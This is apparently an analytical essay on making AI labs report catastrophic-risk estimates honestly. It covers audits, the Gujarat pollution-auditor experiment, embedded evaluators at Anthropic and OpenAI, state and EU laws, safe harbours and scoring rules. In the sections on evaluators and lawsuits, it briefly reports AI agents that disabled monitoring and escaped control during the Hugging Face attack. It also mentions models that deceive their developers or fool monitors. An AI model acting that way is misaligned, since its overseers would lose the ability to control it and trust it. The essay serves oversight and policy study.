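A gains from reporting a risk below 1%, so the pool should check the low estimates that labs give for their own models. If A reports 3%, the pool blocks the release, and there is little point in checking whether A overstated the risk. B gains from overstating the risk of A's model, so the pool should check B's high estimates.

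Take the earlier example of 100 models, of which 50 carry a risk of 0.5% and the rest carry 3% or 10%. If every lab is honest, the pool has 50 low reports, and it could audit all of them or a random sample. Suppose an audit uncovers a false report 40% of the time and the penalty is 100. Auditing one low report in five, or 10 in total, then gives a false report an 8% chance of being detected, which is just enough to deter lying. If an audit uncovers a false report only 5% of the time, even auditing all 50 won't deter anyone.

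Audits of risk estimates might well be that weak. Test results can't prove that A's 0.9% is false, so the auditor would need a draft or a message showing that A's staff believed 3%. Finding it among a lab's records is hard too. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

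### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An auditor can also gain from a false report, especially if the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, that tested whether changing this arrangement makes auditors more honest.

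Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory yearly audits for highly polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the regulator. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would typically have cost about $800 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

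The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues picked about half of them at random and changed the rules for their audits.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 | A central fund, about $900 |
| Who rechecked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% |
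| Reward for accuracy | None | Up to $350 more per audit, in the second year |

The colleges' staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the experiment they did the same at some of the plants on the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the staff's measurements under both sets of rules.

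Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is soot and dust in the air, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still reported that 39% of plants were just under the limit for particulate matter, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

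Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could rule out that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant on the new system than at one on the old.

About six months after the last audits, plants on the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants on the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

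Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It did use them, cutting off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits of A would similarly change little unless the pool were prepared to block A's release.

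Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. The researchers argue that each change depends on the others. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still have reason to skip it. A pool that paid auditors from a central fund but let each lab choose its own auditor might therefore achieve little.

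Rechecking would be harder for AI. The colleges could measure the same chimney again with the same instruments. A second evaluator could rerun A's tests or search the same logs, which would expose an auditor who had skipped the work, but it would have nothing to measure again if the auditor had simply accepted A's judgement that the risk was 0.9%. AI also has far fewer qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, so a plant was unlikely to get the same one repeatedly, whereas three or four AI evaluators would soon know every lab well.

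Cost is a smaller obstacle. Even if a thorough audit of a frontier model cost $20 million, that would be 0.25% of what A gains from releasing the model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

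Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Six METR employees have offices and computers at Anthropic and can use internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

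Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, some, including the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. A middle group sees more and can publish without permission.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This removes one motive that Gujarat's auditors had. But Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Anthropic compares its approach to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But those inspectors work for the regulator, and a bank can't replace them with more agreeable ones.

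An evaluator that takes no money can still want to be invited back, as METR admitted after the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI's terms, which it announced on 16 November, are more restrictive. It signed agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Length or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six people for four months |
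| METR | Misbehaviour by a model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) | One training run at first |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious organisations, and no law forced OpenAI to let them in. But thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors have no access to staff conversations on Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they can speak to. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, says he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that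 Altman had already promised.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

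According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI has compensated outside assessors with money or subsidised computing power, and says the payment never depends on the results. Plants in Gujarat could have said the same of the fees they paid their auditors, since an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to report favourably even without an explicit offer. Fees may not be the largest sum involved, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down.

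METR now works under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, much as some Gujarat audit firms worked under both systems. But if METR's report on OpenAI turned out milder than its report on Anthropic, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI's model was safer or METR had seen less of it. Nobody appears to be assigned to repeat a sample of METR's work, as the engineering colleges did for Gujarat's auditors. The four assessors at OpenAI won't repeat one another's work either, because each has a different subject.

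### The White House Accord and state law

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to aim to hold each board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027, CNA reported.

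Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did. The Accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. Independent directors may be more willing than managers to hear bad news, but they still owe their duty to the company.

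OpenAI says its new assessments help meet its commitments under the Accord, so an auditor that examines one training run or one set of tests might satisfy the Accord.

Professional auditors have noticed the gap. One argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that the Accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Both work for firms that sell audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but evidence from Gujarat supports their argument, since plants there could buy an audit for less than it cost to carry one out.

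Accrediting auditors, as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do, is unlikely to be enough. Gujarat certified its auditors, and they still reported that plants were clean when they weren't.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A legal duty improves on the Accord because a lab can't abandon it when it becomes inconvenient. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and Illinois could get the same kind of reports Gujarat did if labs choose and pay their auditors and nobody rechecks the work.

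A pool could do better by collecting a fee from every member and letting a neutral body assign the auditors. Each member wants the others to have strict auditors, so they might agree to a system that none of them would adopt alone. But they might also realise that each of them will need approval soon and settle on lenient auditors for everyone.

### Whistleblowers

A's own employees are the people most likely to know that it changed its estimate from 3% to 0.9%. Suppose 20 of them know, and each has a 2% chance of telling an auditor, a regulator or a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 33%, and a penalty of 24 would be enough to deter A. If fear of losing their jobs cuts each person's chance to 0.25%, that chance falls to 4.9%, and no penalty that A could pay would be enough. A could also let fewer people know. With only three, the chance that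 at least one speaks up is 5.9%, even if each still has a 2% chance of doing so.

Laws that protect whistleblowers can do as much as larger fines. According to Tam, Connecticut has adopted rules on whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks. But a company's written policy may not reflect how it treats people who speak out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but says Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

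OpenAI recently fired three researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outside safety researchers. thezvi points out that this could deter other staff, whether or not OpenAI was right to fire the three.

A whistleblower can be mistaken or bear a grudge, and one who has moved to B works for a company that gains from the accusation. An auditor inside A could check the claim against A's drafts, and the whistleblower could tell the auditor which drafts to ask for. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can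 tell its readers about the refusal but not what the employee said.

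## Legal penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk

If an auditor finds that lab A changed its estimate from 3% to 0.9%, the pool can expel A, but only a government can fine the company or prosecute its managers. California has banned false statements about catastrophic AI risk since January 2026, and New York's ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU can fine developers that mislead its officials, and older US laws against fraud may also apply. These laws work better against a false test result than against a false probability, and most of the fines are tiny compared with the $8 billion that A gains by releasing its model now.

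### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids these companies to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do.

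Under this law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

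SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk makes no exception for private ones, so it would apparently cover a report that A sent only to B and C. But it applies only when a lab misleads people about its own models. If B told the pool that A's model carried a 10% risk while believing it was 0.5%, B would not break the ban, and A would have to rely on older laws against disparaging a competitor's product. A lab could break the ban by exaggerating the danger of its own models, as Aidan Gomez and other critics suspect some labs do.

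California's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. In the LIBOR cases, the UK Supreme Court held that an opinion was false only if the person giving it didn't genuinely hold it, but a Californian lab that sincerely believed a careless estimate wouldn't be covered by this exception. The state would still have to show that the estimate was false or misleading.

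The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, and only developers above the $500 million revenue threshold have to pay. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill. They also added the good-faith exception and dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models that labs use only internally.

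Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't obtain the summaries through records requests, which gives a developer less reason to write them with investors in mind, but also means that rivals and journalists can't compare them with the developer's public statements. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports and protect the summaries, but not to check whether the summaries are accurate. It also doesn't specify what they must contain, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out.

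The attorney general would probably need an insider to uncover a false estimate. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from punishment by their lab if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large labs must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. The law could preserve some of the evidence too. Labs may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the originals for five years.

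### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law. The ban on misleading statements and the good-faith exception match California's nearly word for word.

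New York's penalties are somewhat higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general enforces them, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will collect the reports. A lab that wants a different schedule for its internal-risk summaries needs the office's approval, whereas in California it only has to announce the schedule.

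The new office must also consider passing the summaries to the attorney general. Sharing them would make them more useful as evidence, but a lab that expects a prosecutor to read its summary may write less in it.

Developers in New York must also file a separate statement of their owners, addresses and contacts. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to correct false information in the statement, but the statement doesn't include risk estimates.

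Both laws require labs to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The definition is narrow. OpenAI waited 29 days to email Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, but the California deadline probably didn't apply, because the break-in injured nobody and caused no catastrophic damage. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI could reply that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

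### Article 101 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026.

A company can be liable if it breaks the act's rules for such models, refuses the Commission access to a model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission asks for it. The Commission only has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so it doesn't need a message in which A's staff admit to lying. Supplying incomplete information includes withholding test evidence.

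Article 101 doesn't directly cover what A tells B and C. But the Commission could request both A's report to the pool and the internal drafts behind it, and fine A if A's response left out the draft with the 3% estimate.

The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This could deter A more than the fine, because A would lose part of the $8 billion. However, the Commission would need grounds for thinking the model was dangerous, and the main evidence might be the risk estimate A had understated.

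### US laws that already apply

Federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the federal government or conceal a material fact from it by a trick or scheme. The law would cover a lab that lied about its model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce. It would not cover a lie told only to the other labs in the pool, so members would have a stronger reason to be honest if the pool submitted their reports to the center.

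The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company meant to mislead them. A lab that advertised its model as safe while its own staff thought otherwise could violate the Act. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for deception unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* also removed the agency's main way of recovering money for consumers.

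Securities law may matter more as labs prepare to sell shares to the public. A company that lists its shares must file a detailed description of its business and risks. If the filing contains an important false statement, investors can sue the company for their losses, even if the company made an honest mistake. Suppose A raised $60 billion, its filing described its model as low-risk, and the shares fell by 30% when the 3% estimate came out. Investors could claim up to $18 billion, though A could reduce this by proving something else caused part of the fall.

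Securities suits protect investors rather than the public. In the running example, A's owners lose 100 in a catastrophe and everyone else loses 9,900. A securities suit could recover only part of the 100, and by then A might have no money left to pay it.

Congress has not passed a law specifically on false statements about AI risk. Several bipartisan bills would require independent audits and incident reports, but none has become law, according to Tam. A federal law could weaken the state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

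### When an opinion is false

A prosecutor who wanted to punish A for reporting 0.9% would have to show that 0.9% was false. Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove that, because A could say that unlikely events sometimes happen.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). When Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, sold shares, it told investors that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares claimed that Omnicare had misled them.

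The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it gives, or if the opinion includes a false fact. If A wrote "we believe the risk is 0.9% because nobody got past our safeguards in 1,000 attempts", and 40 attempts had succeeded, its claim about the attempts would be false whatever A believed about the risk.

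An opinion can also mislead by leaving something out, because readers expect a company's opinion to have some reasonable basis. The Court gave the example of a company that says its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. But a company doesn't have to mention every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer objected, the company could leave out the objection, even if the junior lawyer later proved right.

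Developer A would probably mislead readers if its whole risk team had settled on 3% and its managers published 0.9% without mentioning the higher figure, but probably not if only one of seven assessors had said 3%. The case is harder if three teams each understate their own part of the estimate, because no document would show that anyone believed 3%.

*Omnicare* concerned share offerings, and a court might read SB 53 differently. But any court would have to separate the facts in a risk report from the judgements. Here is how some of A's possible statements might fare:

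| Statement in A's report | What it claims | Evidence that could prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| "Testers made 1,000 attempts and none succeeded" | A fact about tests | Test logs |
| "An outside evaluator had three weeks with the final model" | A fact about the process | Contracts and access records |
| "None of our assessors put the risk above 1%" | A fact about A's own staff | Drafts, messages and witnesses |
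| "We believe the risk is 0.9%" | A fact about what A believes | Drafts and messages, if they exist |
| "The risk is 0.9%" | A judgement about the world | Probably none, unless A didn't believe it |

A pool could use this by asking for more statements like the third one. If each lab had to report the highest estimate that any of its assessors gave, a lab that hid a 3% estimate would be lying about a fact. A's managers could still pick assessors who were unlikely to say 3%, but they would have to do so before seeing the results.

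The same approach could work for models that a lab uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that labs report how long these models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get the models to fool their monitors. Investigators could check these reports against the lab's records.

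Regulators could also standardise how labs estimate probabilities. SB 53 largely leaves the method open, and the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, as Jackson and colleagues point out. They describe one method that gives a range of risk instead of a single number and requires assessors to write down their assumptions. Outsiders could then see which assumption A had changed between drafts, and A would find it harder to defend a number that didn't follow from its assumptions.

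### How the fines compare with the gain

A fine deters A only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as A's gain. The table compares the largest penalty under each law with a gain of $8 billion, assuming A has a turnover of $70 billion and breaks each law once.

| Law | Largest penalty ($ billion) | Chance of detection needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 0.001 | Can't deter A |
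| RAISE Act, repeat violation | 0.003 | Can't deter A |
| Article 101 (3% of turnover) | 2.1 | Can't deter A |
| US false-statements law (twice the gain) | 16 | 50% |
| Securities suit after a share sale, as in the example above | 18 | 44% |

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so California would have to prove 8,000 separate violations to take away A's entire $8 billion gain. Restoring the original $10 million maximum would only reduce that to 800. A fine under Article 101 would match the gain only if A's turnover reached about $267 billion.

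If A were certain to pay the EU's fine of 2.1, releasing the model would be worth 5.9 to it instead of 8, before counting the risk. Its break-even risk would fall from 8% to 5.9%, so A would tell the truth about a model with a 7% risk but still lie about one with a 3% risk.

Among the laws that set a fine, the US false-statements law has the largest penalty because federal judges can fine an offender up to twice what it gained from the crime. However, prosecutors would have to prove the size of the gain, and a judge can ignore this rule if calculating the gain would complicate sentencing too much. Prosecutors would also have to prove that someone lied on purpose, and courts have overturned LIBOR convictions in both Britain and the United States.

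Prison may deter managers more than a fine deters the company, because managers personally receive only a fraction of the $8 billion. But they can avoid the risk of prison by never writing down an estimate they would have to lie about.

### Accusations and investigations so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 was that OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

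OpenAI said it had complied with the law. It argued that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

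OpenAI's claim about autonomy would be hard to call false, since it was an opinion and OpenAI disclosed its basis. But SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. California could therefore fine OpenAI for leaving out the safeguards even if OpenAI sincerely believed it didn't need them. A vague framework lowers a developer's risk of such a fine because it is harder to violate.

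The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the alleged violation was embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of labs, which can choose their own safety plan and change it as needed.

California's largest case relies mainly on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, and the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena to OpenAI soon afterwards (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public and that its testing of dangerous models created a public nuisance.

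California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An assurance about controls is a better basis for a lawsuit than a probability would be, because a court can check the company's records to see whether the controls existed. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that its effort to address the problem has been extensive and transparent.

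Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he alleges, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The amount a lab would have to give up grows with its gain, whereas SB 53's penalties have a fixed maximum. But a lab that loses only what it gained, and only when it is caught, still profits on average.

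California's unfair competition law, on which the suit partly rests, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, partly under this law. That is about 302 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, but less than 4% of A's gain.

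Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, claiming that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). The state is asking the court to hold Altman personally liable, according to the complaint published by the Florida Attorney General. Other states have since sued OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice. These cases concern ordinary users rather than catastrophes, but the suppression Florida alleges closely resembles a lab hiding its staff's 3% risk estimate.

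The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). ABC News described the subject as unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and a source said it planned to seek testimony from their top executives (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

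When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Investigations like this can take years and end without a case. In 2023 the FTC asked OpenAI for its public statements about the limitations and risks of its products, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The new demands could reveal more if they let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what their staff wrote at the time.

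### When honesty becomes evidence

Legal penalties can also make reports less informative. In the California suit, Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. He cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade, and its disclosures that its internal agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. These arguments are legitimate, since a company that sees a danger has more reason to guard against it, but they could lead another lab's lawyers to conclude that the lab should say less.

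The threat of lawsuits can give developer A a reason to understate a risk that it would otherwise report honestly. Suppose A believes its model carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, which is under the pool's 1% limit, so A doesn't need to lie to get approval. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit, and that a written estimate of 0.5% would add $2 billion to the damages by showing that A knew of the danger. Writing down the honest number then costs A $200 million on average, while the largest fine for a false number under SB 53 is $1 million.

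A developer could conceal its risk estimate without lying. It could write that the risk is "acceptably low", which nobody could prove false, or tell its staff to discuss probabilities only in meetings. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments and the results, but it doesn't require a probability. If staff never write down their estimates, auditors and whistleblowers also have less evidence to find.

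One answer is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who meet certain conditions from legal consequences. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use the reports to punish them, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within 10 days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

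US courts also bar accident victims from using a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent, because companies might otherwise avoid making improvements. In 2015 Congress similarly barred lawsuits against companies for sharing technical details of cyber threats, and exempted the sharing from antitrust law. A pool of AI labs would probably need both kinds of protection.

Securities law has a safe harbour for predictions, such as sales forecasts, that come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. But Congress excluded initial public offerings, so a lab couldn't rely on it for the estimates it gives when it first lists its shares.

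A safe harbour for risk reports could bar people from using a developer's estimate against it in court if the developer sent the estimate to the pool before the release decision and then obeyed that decision. A developer that knowingly misreported the risk would lose this protection. The rule should protect the estimate but not the test logs and incident records behind it. Otherwise, a developer could keep damaging evidence from victims by attaching it to a report.

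Victims would still lose the use of a lab's own estimate, which might be the best evidence that it had ignored a danger. The good-faith exceptions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are narrower. They protect a lab from a claim that its estimate was false, but they don't stop someone from using an honest estimate to show that the lab knew about the risk.

A safe harbour also wouldn't help much with the most dangerous lies. It would remove A's reason to understate a 0.5% risk, because a lawsuit is all A fears in that case. But if A believes the risk is 3%, an honest report stops a release that is worth 5 to A, and immunity from lawsuits wouldn't make up for that loss.

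## Scoring rules and peer prediction

An honest report of a 3% risk costs lab A $5 billion, and the pool could try to outweigh that loss by paying labs for accuracy. Economists call a payment for forecasts a proper scoring rule if it is highest on average when the forecaster reports what it believes.

### How the Brier score rewards honesty

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed the best-known proper scoring rule in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. In one common version, a forecaster who gives an event the probability r scores 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. A forecaster who is certain scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

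If the forecaster really believes the probability is p, its average score is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is a loss unless r equals p, so the forecaster does best to report p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects to score 0.79 by reporting 30%, 0.78 by reporting 20% and 0.70 by reporting zero. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) gives the same argument for a rescaled version of the rule.

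### When the forecaster wants a low number

Weather forecasters don't lose money by forecasting rain. Suppose that a lab loses an amount g for each unit of risk it reports, where a unit is the whole distance from 0 to 1, and that the pool multiplies the Brier score by a weight w. The lab's average payoff is then

w[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²] − gr

which is highest when

r = p − g ÷ (2w)

With a stake of g = 0.2 and a scoring weight of w = 1, a lab that believes the risk is 0.30 reports 0.20. A small understatement barely lowers its score, because the penalty is the square of the error, but the money it saves is proportional to the error. Any stake therefore causes some underreporting. Raising w to 10 would bring the report up to 0.29. With w = 1, a pool that knew g could add the missing 0.10 back, but every lab that believed 0.10 or less would report zero, and the pool couldn't tell those labs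 apart.

In the running example, A's loss comes all at once, when its report crosses the pool's 1% limit. If A believes 3% and reports just under 1%, its error is 0.02 and its average score falls by 0.0004. The lie is worth $5 billion, so deterring it would take a weight of $5 billion ÷ 0.0004, or $12.5 trillion. The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes about rare events more severely. It lowers the required weight to about $380 billion, still almost four times everything A has to lose.

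### Scoring a forecast of catastrophe

Even a pool with unlimited money would have trouble eliciting honest reports, because nobody collects a payment after a catastrophe. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, gives the example of someone who has to estimate the chance that a company will go bankrupt next quarter. The company will pay her after the quarter ends, so she cares only about the case where it survives, and she reports zero. Similarly, A earns 1 − r² if the world survives and nothing it can use if it doesn't, so its best report is zero whether it believes the risk is 0.5% or 10%.

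The pool could avoid this problem by paying in advance. Before the release, it would pay A the score A would earn in a catastrophe. If the world survived, the two would settle the difference between that payment and the score A had earned. On average, A would then earn the Brier score, so honesty would again be its best strategy, as long as A valued money it might have little time to spend.

These payments would be too large to enforce, though. With a weight of $12.5 trillion, A would receive $490 billion more in advance for reporting 3% than for reporting 1%, but would have to repay $500 billion more if no catastrophe happened. A has only $100 billion to lose, so nobody could rely on it to repay that much.

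The pool also can't score a forecast about a release that it blocks. If A reports 3%, the pool never finds out what the model would have done, so it only scores estimates below its limit. Lehmann notes that scoring rules still work if there is only some chance that anyone will check a forecast, but that chance mustn't depend on the forecast. The pool would therefore have to release some of the models it considered too dangerous. Releasing one in 100 of the models with a 3% risk would cost the world an average of $2.9 billion for each such model that labs propose.

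### Scoring events that happen sooner

Labs could also forecast smaller events. Some of these happen before a release, so the pool would learn the outcome even if it later blocked the model.

| Event a lab could forecast | When the pool learns the outcome | Still works if the pool blocks the release? |
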